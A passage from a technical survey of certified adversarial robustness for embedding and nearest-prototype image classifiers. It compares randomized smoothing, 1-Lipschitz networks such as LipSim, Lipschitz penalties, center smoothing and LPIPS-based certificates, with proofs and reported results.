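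Some reported radii exceed this limit. At σ = 0.125, the paper reports 4.8% of SigLIP 2's retrievals as certified at a radius of 0.375, which is 3σ. It also reports 50% of CLIP's classifications as certified at a radius of 1.0, which is 2σ at σ = 0.5. These would remain certified after the deduction only if the clean embeddings were at least 86° from every boundary, but the greatest possible angle for 50 mutually orthogonal prototypes is about 46°. Using 100 times as many copies would raise the limit only to 2.9σ, so a sharper inequality for scores close to one would be more useful.

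Attacks suggest that similarity is more robust than the certificates show. The researchers used an adaptive form of projected gradient descent to push the embedding away from the clean one. With CLIP at σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 2, more than four times the average certified radius, left the similarity above 0.5 for 98.0% of the images. At length 4, the share fell to 58.2%.

The same kind of attack is a weaker test of classification. With perturbations of length 16, the similarity stayed above 0.5 for only 0.6% of the images, yet CLIP still classified 86.2% correctly. The attack tried to move the embedding away from its starting point, not towards another class, so an attack aimed at the prediction could reduce accuracy much more.

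The researchers also put the smoothed encoder into LLaVA-1.5, a language model that accepts images. Under the strongest attack they tried, its accuracy on an image classification task rose from 3.8% to 87.2%. They averaged only eight noisy copies, which raised the time per image from 0.53 seconds with a single copy to 0.89 seconds. This is fast enough for practical use, but eight copies are far too few for a certificate. At α = 0.001 the Hoeffding deduction would be 0.66, and even a perfect average score of 1 is only 0.5 above the boundary.

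## Building the Lipschitz bound into the network

Smoothing estimates an average, which takes thousands of runs of the encoder per input and leaves a small chance of error. If the encoder itself has a known Lipschitz constant L, a single run is enough to compute the certificate γ/L, with no chance of error. This is Brau and colleagues' main argument for building L into the network. In *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) report that a large network of this kind processed the whole TinyImageNet validation set of small photographs in eight seconds on four graphics processors.

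The drawback is that someone has to design and train such a network, whereas smoothing works on any encoder. Most large pretrained image encoders are transformers, which rely on an operation called attention. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

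### Layers that never increase distances

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound too loose to be useful for most networks, since even 20 layers with a constant of 2 give a bound of about a million. But if every layer has a constant of at most one, so does the whole network, however deep it is.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer Wx + b is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector, so dividing W by that factor makes the layer 1-Lipschitz. But the layer then shrinks vectors in every direction that W stretched less. This shrinkage compounds over many layers, and the margins can almost vanish.

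LipSim uses the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) of Araujo and colleagues, named after semidefinite programming, the branch of optimisation that it comes from. The layer keeps its input and subtracts a correction:

h(x) = x − 2W T⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and T is a diagonal matrix with entries

T_i = Σ_j |(WᵀW)_ij| · q_j/q_i.

The network learns W, b and the positive numbers q_i during training. Because the layer adds to its own input, its output has the same number of coordinates as the input. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) therefore pads the network's input with zeros up to the width of the layers, which leaves all distances unchanged.

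With a single neuron, W is one vector w and T is |w|². The layer leaves points with w·x + b ≤ 0 where they are and reflects all others across the plane w·x + b = 0. Like folding a sheet of paper, this can bring two points closer together but never moves them farther apart.

The proof for many neurons compares two inputs that differ by d. Let v = Wᵀd be the resulting change in the ReLU's input, and s the change in its output.

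1. The outputs of the layer differ by d − 2WT⁻¹s. The squared length of this difference is |d|² − 4 Σ v_i s_i/T_i + 4|WT⁻¹s|².
2. ReLU never reverses or enlarges a change, so v_i s_i ≥ s_i². The middle term therefore subtracts at least 4 Σ s_i²/T_i.
3. The entries of T are large enough that |Wa|² ≤ Σ T_i a_i² for every vector a. Setting a = T⁻¹s shows that the last term adds at most 4 Σ s_i²/T_i.
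4. The squared length is therefore at most |d|².

The inequality in step 3 follows from writing |Wa|² as the sum over i and j of (WᵀW)_ij a_i a_j and bounding each |a_i a_j| by ½(a_i² q_j/q_i + a_j² q_i/q_j).

A small change in the code can break this guarantee. The original SLL software divided by q_i + 10⁻⁶ instead of q_i to avoid dividing by zero, which makes T_i too small when q_i is tiny. In the single-neuron layer, q = 10⁻⁶ halves T, so the layer can triple distances. After other researchers pointed out the problem, Araujo and colleagues published corrected results. For their largest CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy fell from 27.3% to 21.5% at radius 1, but only from 65.8% to 64.6% at radius 0.14.

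The LipSim paper does not mention the problem. Its printed formula leaves out the q_i, and without them the error would be negligible, but the accompanying text still refers to them, so it is unclear whether the error affects LipSim's scores.

Brau and colleagues describe a similar risk in networks that divide W by an estimate of its largest stretch. The usual method approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates L and inflates the radius.

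### How LipSim learns its embeddings

LipSim predicts which of two images, x_0 or x_1, looks more like a reference image x. This is nearest-prototype classification with two classes and one example per class, where x is the input and f(x_0) and f(x_1) are the prototypes.

When Ghazanfari and colleagues wrote, the best metric for this task was DreamSim, which joins the embeddings of three vision transformers and compares the joined embeddings by cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity). DreamSim has no useful Lipschitz bound, so they used distillation, training a 1-Lipschitz network to imitate it. The network has 20 convolutional and 7 dense SLL layers.

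Training had two stages. In the first, the network learned to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings of ImageNet photographs, without using the labels. It also had to give copies with altered colours the same embeddings as the originals, which discouraged it from relying on colour. The second stage fine-tuned the network on NIGHT, a dataset of image triplets with human judgements, using a hinge loss that penalises the network unless the correct image is closer than the other by at least a chosen margin.

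Before the comparison, the encoder shifts the outputs of the last SLL layer by adding the same vector to each, which makes them longer. It then projects them onto the unit ball, which shortens any vector longer than one to length one. Neither step increases distances, so the complete encoder is still 1-Lipschitz.

### The radius for two reference images

Suppose x_1 is the closer image. With embeddings of length one, the difference between the two cosine distances is

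M = f(x)·(f(x_1) − f(x_0)).

A change δ to the input moves f(x) by at most |δ|, so M falls by at most |δ|·|f(x_0) − f(x_1)|. The certified radius is therefore

M/|f(x_0) − f(x_1)|.

This is the exact distance to the boundary between two unit prototypes, divided by L = 1. The formula correctly leaves the norm unsquared, unlike that of Pautov and colleagues. The last line of the printed proof mistakenly has a plus sign inside the norm, but the theorem is correct.

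Ghazanfari and colleagues compare their radius with a general rule for classifiers that give each class a score. If the vector of scores is L-Lipschitz, dividing the top score's lead over the second-highest by √2·L gives a certified radius. Here each of the two cosine distances is 1-Lipschitz, so the pair is √2-Lipschitz and the rule gives a radius of M/2.

The new radius is never smaller than the general one, because two unit vectors are at most 2 apart. The general rule covers the case where one score falls and the other rises, both at the full rate, which is possible only if the two images have opposite embeddings. For embeddings at an angle θ, the new radius is larger by a factor of 1/sin(θ/2), which is 2 at 60° and 5.8 at 20°. For example, if f(x) coincides with f(x_1) and f(x_0) is 20° away, the radius is 0.174 instead of 0.030. The gain is largest for similar images, which have the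 smallest margins.

### Certified and attacked scores

The natural score is the share of unperturbed NIGHT triplets on which the metric agrees with the human judgement. Guessing would give 50%. The certified score is the certified accuracy on the same triplets. The table shows how both depend on the margin in the hinge loss.

| Margin in the hinge loss | Natural score | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
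|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

A larger margin more than doubles the certified score at the largest radius but lowers the natural score by 2.7 points. On BAPPS, a dataset of distorted image patches that LipSim was not trained on, the certified scores at radius 0.14 were about half as high. With a margin of 0.4, the certified score at that radius was 31.7% and the natural score was 74.3%.

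The researchers also attacked the reference image with APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. The attacked model was probably the one with a margin of 0.2, judging by its natural score.

| Length of the perturbation | DreamSim | LipSim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| 1.0 | 16.7% | 79.8% |
| 2.0 | 0.9% | 72.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.9% | 61.8% |

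LipSim is much harder to fool than DreamSim, but its certificates cover only 11.2% of triplets at length 0.42, while 82.9% survive an attack of length 0.5. Part of this gap may come from the choice of attack, which can matter a great deal. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.03, LipSim scored 75.3% under ordinary projected gradient descent but only 15.2% under APGD.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, object that LipSim gives up too much natural performance to be practical. They trained CLIP encoders on attacked images. One of these encoders, with no training on NIGHT, scored 91.0% on unperturbed triplets and 79.7% under attacks of length 3. Both scores are higher than LipSim's, although the tests came from different papers. However, these encoders have no certificates, so a stronger attack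 of the same length could lower the 79.7%.

The retrieval test in the LipSim paper is only an illustration, because Ghazanfari and colleagues give no success rate or certificates for it. They searched 500 photographs for the nearest neighbour of a query, attacked the query with a perturbation of length 2, and showed some of the results. After the attack, LipSim sometimes returned a different photograph with similar content.

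A classification test gives a better idea of how much the constraint reduces accuracy. On Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, a vote among the ten nearest training images correctly classified 85.3% of the test images with LipSim and 99.0% with DreamSim.

### Taking the certificate before projection

LipSim's theorem requires embeddings of length one, so Ghazanfari and colleagues withhold a prediction when the unprojected output z(x) is shorter than one. This never happened on the NIGHT dataset.

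But the theorem also assumes that the attacked input's embedding has length one, and checking x does not ensure that. If z(x) has length 1.05, a perturbation of size 0.1 may shorten the embedding to 0.95.

A certificate computed from z(x) avoids the requirement. Let c_1 be the nearest prototype and c_k a competing prototype, both of length one, and let w = (c_1 − c_k)/|c_1 − c_k|.

1. Cosine similarity prefers c_1 exactly when z·w > 0. Rescaling z does not change the sign.
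2. Since z is 1-Lipschitz and w has length one, a change δ lowers z·w by at most |δ|.
3. The prediction is therefore safe against this rival for every change smaller than z(x)·w, which equals |z(x)|·γ_k.

Here γ_k is the distance from the normalised embedding to the boundary, which is LipSim's radius. The new radius is larger by a factor of |z(x)|. With many classes, the certified radius is |z(x)| times the smallest γ_k. For a single boundary, the bound on how far an embedding can turn gives the same radius.

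Projecting first gives a smaller radius because it divides the distance to the boundary by |z(x)|, while the proof uses a global Lipschitz constant of one. Around a long vector, projection also shrinks movements by about the same factor, but the global constant does not reflect this.

By the same argument, if |z(x)| is at least one, LipSim's radius is valid even when an attack shortens the output, because the radius computed from z is at least as large. If |z(x)| is 0.2, the valid radius is one fifth of the radius computed from the normalised embedding, and the system can report that smaller radius instead of withholding a prediction. Short prototypes are harmless because an attacker who alters only x cannot change them, so the system can rescale them to length one.

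The shift makes the difference especially large. Suppose the raw outputs for two prototypes are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), and the input's raw output coincides with the first. Without a shift, the boundary is 0.5 away. Adding (0, 10) to every output lengthens them all to about 10 but leaves the two prototypes only 5.7° apart. The certified radius is then 0.05 if computed after projection, but still 0.5 if computed before it.

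LipSim's published radii could therefore be too small by a large factor. Anyone with the trained model can correct them by multiplying each radius by the length |z(x)|. The correction could not lower any certified score on NIGHT, because every length there is at least one. How much the scores would rise depends on the lengths, which the paper does not report.

With unit prototypes, normalisation does not increase the certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz network. It can still help with training, because a hinge margin of 0.5 means the same for every image if all embeddings have length one. It also makes similarities comparable between images and between models. But a loss on normalised embeddings does not directly optimise the certified radius, whereas a loss that penalises small values of z·w would.

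Prototypes of unequal length complicate this result. If the boundary for normalised embeddings is f·w = b, then in terms of z it is z·w = b|z|, which is a cone rather than a plane when b is not zero. The difference z·w − b|z| changes at a rate of at most 1 + |b|, so the radius |z(x)|·γ_k/(1 + |b|) is valid.

### Penalising violations at random neighbours

Khan and colleagues keep an ordinary network and encourage it to be Lipschitz during training. Their theorem gives the radius γ/L and requires the Lipschitz inequality only for pairs of inputs that include x, which is a weaker condition than a global bound.

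To encourage this condition, they add Gaussian noise to each training input x_i to get a neighbour y_i, and add a penalty to the classification loss:

Σ max(0, |z(x_i) − z(y_i)|² − L²|x_i − y_i|²).

The penalty is zero for pairs that satisfy the inequality. Each batch uses new neighbours, which requires one extra run of the network. Training on attacked images takes much more computation, because constructing each attack requires several forward and backward passes.

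After this stage, they freeze the encoder and fit one prototype per class. Each prototype is an image that people can look at, and it passes through the same encoder. For comparison, they also use a linear layer and a support vector machine (a linear classifier that maximises its margin) on the same embeddings.

The main experiments used a target of L = 0.032 and a penalty weight of 10. The table compares prototype classifiers with and without the penalty. Its last two columns give the average length of the smallest harmful perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack found.

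| Dataset | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Perturbation without penalty | Perturbation with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.1% | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette | 76.4% | 67.2% | 0.387 | 0.414 |

The benefit is clear only on MNIST. When each pixel could change by 0.20, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 81% accuracy under the fast gradient sign attack, compared with 52.9% under projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, the prototype classifier with the penalty was the most robust model against both attacks, but the penalty gave no gain against the Carlini–Wagner attack. On Imagenette, the support vector machine with the penalty did best against projected gradient descent over most of the useful range.

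Even without the penalty, prototypes were more robust than the two linear classifiers against most attacks. Khan and colleagues conclude that the choice of classifier contributed more to robustness than the penalty did.

### Why the target is not a Lipschitz constant

Khan and colleagues measured how often the trained networks violated the inequality on randomly sampled neighbours of training images. They also measured the average stretch, the distance between two embeddings divided by the distance between their inputs.

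| Dataset | Violations at weight 10 | Average stretch at weight 10 | Violations at weight 100 | Accuracy lost by raising the weight from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25% | 0.028 | 4% | 0.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 0.081 | 40% | 11 points |
| Imagenette | 55% | 0.041 | 13% | 46 points |

The target of 0.032 is therefore not a valid L for any of these networks, so dividing γ by it does not give a certified radius. This is why Khan and colleagues call their results empirical.

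Even a violation rate of zero would prove little, because random noise rarely points in the most harmful direction. If a linear map on MNIST's 784 pixels responds to a single direction and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, its average stretch under random noise is only about 0.0285, because the noise lies mostly in the other 783 directions. The researchers measured almost exactly this value. The most favourable case is a linear map that responds equally to 16 directions, the number of embedding dimensions they used for MNIST. An average stretch of 0.028 then implies a constant of about 0.2, still six times the target.

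A network can also reduce the penalty by scaling down all its outputs, because the linear layer used in training can compensate with larger weights. This rescaling does not change the true radius.

The attacks provide only limited evidence of robustness, since each used a single random starting point. Khan and colleagues also warn that, in preliminary experiments with L = 1, they mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack was meant to increase. This misdirected the attack and made the models look much more robust than they were.

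An earlier conference paper by Khalid and Paaßen (2026), *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, also used L = 1 and reported that the penalty improved robustness on all three datasets, but it tested only the fast gradient sign attack. In the later experiments, the penalty had almost no effect on training once L was above about 0.7, so the earlier gains need retesting.

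## Certificates that do not need a normalised embedding

Averaging embeddings under noise gives a Lipschitz bound only if their length is limited, which normalisation ensures. A 1-Lipschitz network doesn't need this limit, but it does need a special architecture. Averaging the classifier's decisions instead of its embeddings can give a certificate without normalisation or a special architecture.

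### Voting over noisy copies

Treat the encoder and its fixed prototypes as a single classifier that maps an input straight to a class. Run it on many noisy copies of x and return the class that wins most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this prediction cannot change within the radius

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_1) − Φ⁻¹(p_2)),

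where p_1 is the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class and p_2 is the probability of the runner-up.

The lemma behind the inverse Gaussian bound gives a short proof:

1. Score an input 1 if the classifier assigns it to the winning class and 0 otherwise. The average score is p_1, so a change δ lowers Φ⁻¹(p_1) by at most |δ|/σ.
2. By the same argument, the change raises Φ⁻¹ of any rival's probability by at most |δ|/σ.
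3. A rival that starts at p_2 can therefore catch up only if 2|δ|/σ is at least Φ⁻¹(p_1) − Φ⁻¹(p_2). Less popular rivals need a larger change.

Because of step 3, the two leading classes are enough to compute the certificate here, unlike with embedding margins, where a third prototype can have the nearest boundary.

The formula contains no lengths or distances in embedding space. Each noisy copy contributes one vote, whether its embedding coincides with a prototype or lies just inside the boundary. The averaging certificates needed unit embeddings to keep their scores between 0 and 1, but a vote is always 0 or 1. The formula therefore holds for raw embeddings and plain class means, with either Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Switching between the two measures may change some votes, and therefore p_1 and p_2, but the proof stays the same.

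Voting and averaging can also give different predictions. Suppose the prototypes are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the first coordinate of the embedding is 0.1 for 60% of the noisy copies and −1 for the rest. The first class wins the vote, but the first coordinate averages −0.34, so the mean embedding is nearer to the second prototype.

The procedure of Cohen and colleagues picks the likely winning class from a small batch of noisy copies, then counts that class's votes in a new, much larger batch. It computes a lower confidence bound on p_1, uses that bound as p_1, sets p_2 to 1 − p_1, and returns the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_1). It abstains if the bound is not above one half. With 100,000 copies and a permitted error probability of 0.001, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 3.8σ.

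Setting p_2 to 1 − p_1 makes the certified radius needlessly small when the other votes are spread over many classes. If the top class gets 45% of the votes and no other class gets more than 10%, the full formula certifies a radius of 0.58σ, while the simplified one certifies nothing.

The guarantee is tight, so no larger radius follows from p_1 and p_2 alone. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, when no other certified defence had worked on that dataset.

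### Reusing the noise when the prompts change

The vote depends on the prototypes, so changing them requires a new count. This matters for CLIP, whose users define classes by writing text prompts. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "Open Vocabulary Certification" for the task of quickly certifying such a classifier for new prompts.

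Their main method works because a new prompt changes the text embeddings but not the image embeddings. The first time they certify an image, they store the embeddings of all 100,000 noisy copies. For a new prompt, they compare the stored embeddings with the new prototypes and recount the votes. This gives the same radius as rerunning the encoder.

With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, this reduced the time per ImageNet image from 67 seconds to 1.44 seconds, a speed-up of about 46 times. Most of the remaining time is spent reading the embeddings from disk, so the speed-up is larger for slower encoders. It was 286 times for one of the transformer encoders and about 1,000 times for the largest ResNet tested.

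The method is useful for testing many prompts on a fixed set of images, but it doesn't help with new images, because the encoder first has to run 100,000 times on each one. Anyone who tries many prompts and keeps the one with the largest radius also has to divide the permitted error probability among all the prompts tried, since all the counts use the same noise.

Storing the noisy embeddings also takes 204.8 megabytes per image and noise level, or about 100 gigabytes for 500 images at one noise level. An averaging certificate would need far less storage because it depends only on the mean of those embeddings, a single vector of 1,024 numbers that could be reused for every later prompt.

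Nirala and colleagues reduce the storage to 8.4 megabytes by fitting a multivariate normal distribution to the embeddings and keeping only its mean and covariance. Drawing new samples from this distribution raises the speed-up to about 137 times, but they acknowledge that the result is no longer a proof. Some of the larger radii were too high. Lowering the estimate of p_1 by 1% removed nearly all of these errors in their tests, but it also limits the radius to 2.33σ.

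They also tried reusing whole certificates. If two prompts give different classes on at most a fraction ζ of the noisy copies, the winning class's probability under the new prompt is at least p_1 − ζ. Showing that ζ is small takes only 10,000 copies. This saved little time, because even prompts whose text embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.98 often produced very different vote shares. For the ResNet-50 encoder on ImageNet, certification became 1.68 times as fast at σ = 0.12 and slightly slower at σ = 1.

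This variant uses the same 10,000 copies to pick the most similar of 70 known prompts and then to estimate ζ. The smallest of 70 estimates is likely to be too small by chance, so the permitted error probabilities should be divided by 70 to correct for this.

All of these radii apply to images after CLIP's preprocessing, and Nirala and colleagues report that robustness in the original pixels is quite limited. Converting a radius to the original pixels requires dividing it by the Lipschitz constant of the preprocessing. For example, enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels turns each pixel into 49, which multiplies the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation by about seven. A radius of 0.7 after enlargement therefore corresponds to about 0.1 before it.

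### Center smoothing

Voting requires a finite set of classes, but *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) certifies models whose outputs are points in a space with a distance, such as images, bounding boxes or embeddings. The smoothed model returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs for noisy copies of the input. The certificate bounds how far this centre can move when the input changes by a given amount.

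Let c and c′ be the centres for the input x and a changed input x′, respectively. Suppose we know a radius R such that the ball of radius R around c contains more than half of the noisy outputs at every x′ within the permitted change.

1. The smallest ball around c′ contains at least half of the noisy outputs at x′, and the ball of radius R around c contains more than half of them. The two balls must therefore have a point y in common.
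2. The smallest ball has a radius of at most R, because the ball around c is already big enough to hold half of the outputs.
3. By the triangle inequality, d(c, c′) ≤ d(c, y) + d(y, c′) ≤ 2R.

The first step only shows that the balls overlap. The triangle inequality turns this into a limit on the distance between their centres.

To find R, Kumar and Goldstein classify each noisy output as inside or outside the ball. If the input may change by up to σ, the ball has to contain about 84% of the noisy outputs at x to guarantee that it contains at least half of those at x′. For a change of up to 2σ, it has to contain about 98%.

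Finding the smallest ball exactly is intractable for some distances. Kumar and Goldstein instead choose the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. Any two points in the best ball are at most two radii apart, so this choice at most doubles the radius. The final bound becomes 3R, though for Euclidean distance better algorithms can bring it close to 2R. Kumar and Goldstein generally used 10,000 noisy copies to find the centre and a million to certify it, and each example took one to three minutes on a single graphics processor.

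In one experiment they certified a face detector. For input changes of up to 0.5, with σ set to half the size of the change, the certificate guaranteed in the median case that the box drawn on an attacked photograph would overlap the original box by at least 80%.

Center smoothing does not need normalised embeddings because a few extreme outputs cannot move the centre far, whereas one very long vector can dominate a mean. It can also certify a nearest-prototype decision, although Kumar and Goldstein did not test this. The predicted class cannot change if the certified movement is smaller than the distance from the centre to the nearest decision boundary.

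But this use requires embeddings that are very stable under noise. If the embeddings and prototypes do have length one, the margin is at most one, so a bound of 3R is useful only if R is below one third, which corresponds to an angle of 19°. To certify a change of size σ, about 84% of the noisy embeddings would have to lie within 19° of the centre. The CLIP embeddings in *Feature-Space Smoothing* had an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.62 to the clean embedding at σ = 0.5, which corresponds to 52°. Even with the added denoising networks, the average similarity was 0.89, or 27°. Center smoothing would probably certify few of these images.

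### Perceptual distances and the triangle inequality

Some common measures of similarity violate the triangle inequality. One is cosine distance, which for unit vectors is half the squared Euclidean distance. Squared distances can violate the inequality even on a line. For the points 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance between the ends is 4, but the squared distances between neighbours sum to 2.

Squared distances satisfy a weaker form of the triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ 2(d(a, b) + d(b, c)), and Kumar and Goldstein adapt their proof to it. Two points in the best ball can then be up to four radii apart instead of two, and the last step of the proof doubles the sum, so the bound grows from 3R to 2(R + 4R) = 10R.

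They apply this to LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares two images by their activations in a fixed neural network. It matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. They test an image generator, and the attacker can change its 128 input variables by a distance of only 0.01 to 0.05.

Ghazanfari and colleagues object that the weaker rule makes the bound "excessively loose" for perceptual distances, and that sampling for every input takes a lot of computation. The objection is fair, and the looseness is hard to avoid. Taking the square root of the distance restores the triangle inequality and the factor of 3, but squaring the result to return to the original scale gives 9R, only slightly better than 10R. The 1-Lipschitz network that Ghazanfari and colleagues use has no such factor.

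### Prototypes in pixel space

The simplest way to avoid an encoder that stretches distances is to compare the input directly with prototypes that are themselves images. The Lipschitz constant L is then one, so the margin is the certified radius.

*Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) develops such a certificate for learning vector quantization, a family of methods that learns prototypes during training instead of averaging examples, and usually gives each class many of them. The certificate is the triangle-inequality margin between the nearest prototype and the nearest prototype of another class. It holds for any distance that comes from a seminorm, a measure of length that may ignore some directions, such as irrelevant pixels.

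Computing the certificate takes almost no time once the classifier has made its prediction. Saralajew and colleagues report that their model certified the entire CIFAR-10 test set in the 15 seconds that randomized smoothing needed for one image. On MNIST, a model with 256 prototypes per class was 95.8% accurate, with a certified accuracy of 34.4% at a radius of 1.58.

Most of the shortfall came from the certificate. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) computed the exact distance to the decision boundary for Saralajew and colleagues' model and found that 67.1% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at that radius.

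Images usually lie much farther from the prototypes than the prototypes do from each other, which is where the triangle-inequality margin is weakest. Take an input at 0 on a line, its own prototype at 1 and a rival at 2. The boundary is 1.5 away, but the margin is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. (The appendix of Voráček and Hein uses this example but prints 1 for the margin, which understates the advantage of their method.)

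Their calculation improves on the margin in several ways:

- It uses the exact distance to the boundary between two prototypes, which is a hyperplane.
- It takes into account that an attacker has to get closer to a rival prototype than to every prototype of the correct class, not just the nearest one.
- It considers only valid images, whose pixel values lie between zero and one.

For the paper's own MNIST model, the average certified radius was 0.39 with the triangle-inequality margin, 1.86 with the distances to the hyperplanes, 1.96 when the limits on pixel values were added, and 1.99 with the exact calculation, which took about half a second per image. The faster bound finds the largest distance over the prototypes of the correct class for each rival, then takes the smallest of these over all rivals. One restatement in the paper swaps the two groups of prototypes, and a program that followed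 it could report radii that are too large.

The improved bounds take little compute, so Voráček and Hein also used them for training. The table compares their model with others on MNIST. At a radius of 1.58, the Lipschitz-bounded network was the best of the deterministic neural networks they list.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 1.58 | Certified at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
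| Prototypes, Voráček and Hein | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 56.1% |
| Prototypes, Saralajew and colleagues | 95.8% | 69.7% | 67.1% | 53.5% |
| Nearest training image | 96.9% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 23.7% |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | 97.0% | not reported | 62.8% | not reported |
| Smoothed network, σ = 0.5 | 98.7% | 81.8% | not reported | 0% |
| Smoothed network, σ = 1 | 93.7% | 62.7% | not reported | 44.9% |

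The prototype models have an advantage in this comparison because their certified accuracy is also their exact robust accuracy. The Lipschitz-bounded network kept 81.9% accuracy under attack at a radius of 1.58, so its true robust accuracy could be higher than that of the prototypes. The smoothed network's zero certified accuracy at radius 2 is probably due to sampling, since 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.9, whatever the vote.

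The same prototypes can certify robustness to other kinds of attack. If the attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, the length |c_k − c_1| in the distance formula becomes the sum of the absolute differences between the prototypes' pixels. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the certified accuracy on MNIST was 85.8%.

Pixel distance works on MNIST because the digits are centred and have plain backgrounds. Khan and colleagues argue that it is not meaningful for images in general, which is why most prototype classifiers use an encoder. On CIFAR-10, the pixel-based model of Saralajew and colleagues, with 128 prototypes per class, had an accuracy of only 48.6% and a certified accuracy of 38.1% at a radius of 0.14. A variant with a single flat 100-dimensional surface per class raised accuracy to 59.5% and certified accuracy to 44.0%. The smoothed networks they list had certified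 accuracies of 66% and about 73% at the same radius.

### A certificate measured in LPIPS distance

To do better on CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein replaced pixel distance with LPIPS. Their version passes an image through the image classifier AlexNet and takes the activations of several layers. It scales the activation vector at each position in a layer to length one, then divides by the square root of the number of positions in that layer so that layers with more positions do not dominate the distance. It joins the results into one vector φ(x). The LPIPS distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their vectors.

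The prototypes are points in this space, so the hyperplane formula applies again. Normalisation gives every short vector inside φ(x) a fixed length, and AlexNet's activations are never negative, so most points in the space do not correspond to any image. An attacker therefore usually cannot take the shortest straight path to the boundary. Searching only points that satisfy these constraints greatly increased the certified radii.

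The classifier reached 80.3% accuracy on unperturbed images and a certified accuracy of 40.5%. Under an attack designed for LPIPS, its accuracy was 70.3%. Voráček and Hein compare this with a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on LPIPS attacks, which was 71.6% accurate on unperturbed images and 9.8% under attack. The prototypes have an advantage in this comparison because they classify images with the same AlexNet features that define the size of the attack, while the ResNet-50 had to learn its own features.

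The certified radius is a distance between normalised activations, so it guarantees nothing about pixels. AlexNet is an ordinary network without a useful Lipschitz bound, and a tiny change to the pixels can be a large change in LPIPS. Attacks in pixel space confirm this:

| Euclidean length of the pixel change | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | 51% |
| 0.25 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 0% |

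These results do not contradict the certificate. The successful attacks simply moved the image farther in LPIPS than the certified radius allows.

Converting an LPIPS radius into a pixel radius would mean dividing it by the Lipschitz constant of φ. AlexNet itself is an obstacle to this, and so is the normalisation, because all the activations at a position can be zero, and z/|z| is then undefined. If LipSim's 1-Lipschitz encoder replaced φ, a radius certified in its embedding space would also be a valid pixel radius.

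## Which method certifies the larger radius, and at what cost

Averaging and voting use the same noisy copies of the input, so they are easy to compare on one encoder. Korzh and colleagues did this for speaker identification and found that voting gave larger certified radii. Their appendix plots certified accuracy under voting for both encoders, at several noise levels, numbers of enrolled speakers and recording lengths, but does not include a table of values.

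They still recommend averaging, because it does not require class probabilities and may therefore suit metric learning better. This reason is weak, since a vote needs only the nearest centroid for each noisy copy, which the system has to be able to find anyway. Better reasons are that the system can reuse the mean embedding when it enrols new speakers, and that averaging does not need a majority. In Korzh and colleagues' version of voting, more than half of the noisy copies have to go to the same speaker out of 1,118.

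### Two invented encoders

Suppose noise has no effect on an encoder, so every noisy embedding lands on the same point, 0.3 from the boundary. The inverse Gaussian bound then certifies a radius of 0.385σ, however many noisy copies are used. With 100,000 copies, the vote is unanimous and certifies about 3.8σ at α = 0.001.

Averaging certifies the larger radius instead for a different encoder with two prototypes at right angles. Suppose 55% of the noisy embeddings land on the right prototype, which is 0.707 from the boundary, and 45% land just across the boundary, at a signed distance of −0.05. Voting certifies a radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.55), about 0.13σ. The average signed distance is 0.55 × 0.707 − 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.366, which certifies a radius of about 0.48σ.

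A vote records only the side of the boundary, while an average also records the distance. Let p be the share of noisy embeddings on the right side, A their mean distance from the boundary, and B the mean distance of the others. Averaging certifies the larger radius exactly when

(1 − p)(1 − B) > p(1 − A).

The left-hand side is what averaging gains because a wrong embedding counts for less than a full vote, and the right-hand side is what it loses because a correct embedding also counts for less. For the encoder that ignores noise, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 0.7. For the other encoder, they are 0.43 and 0.16.

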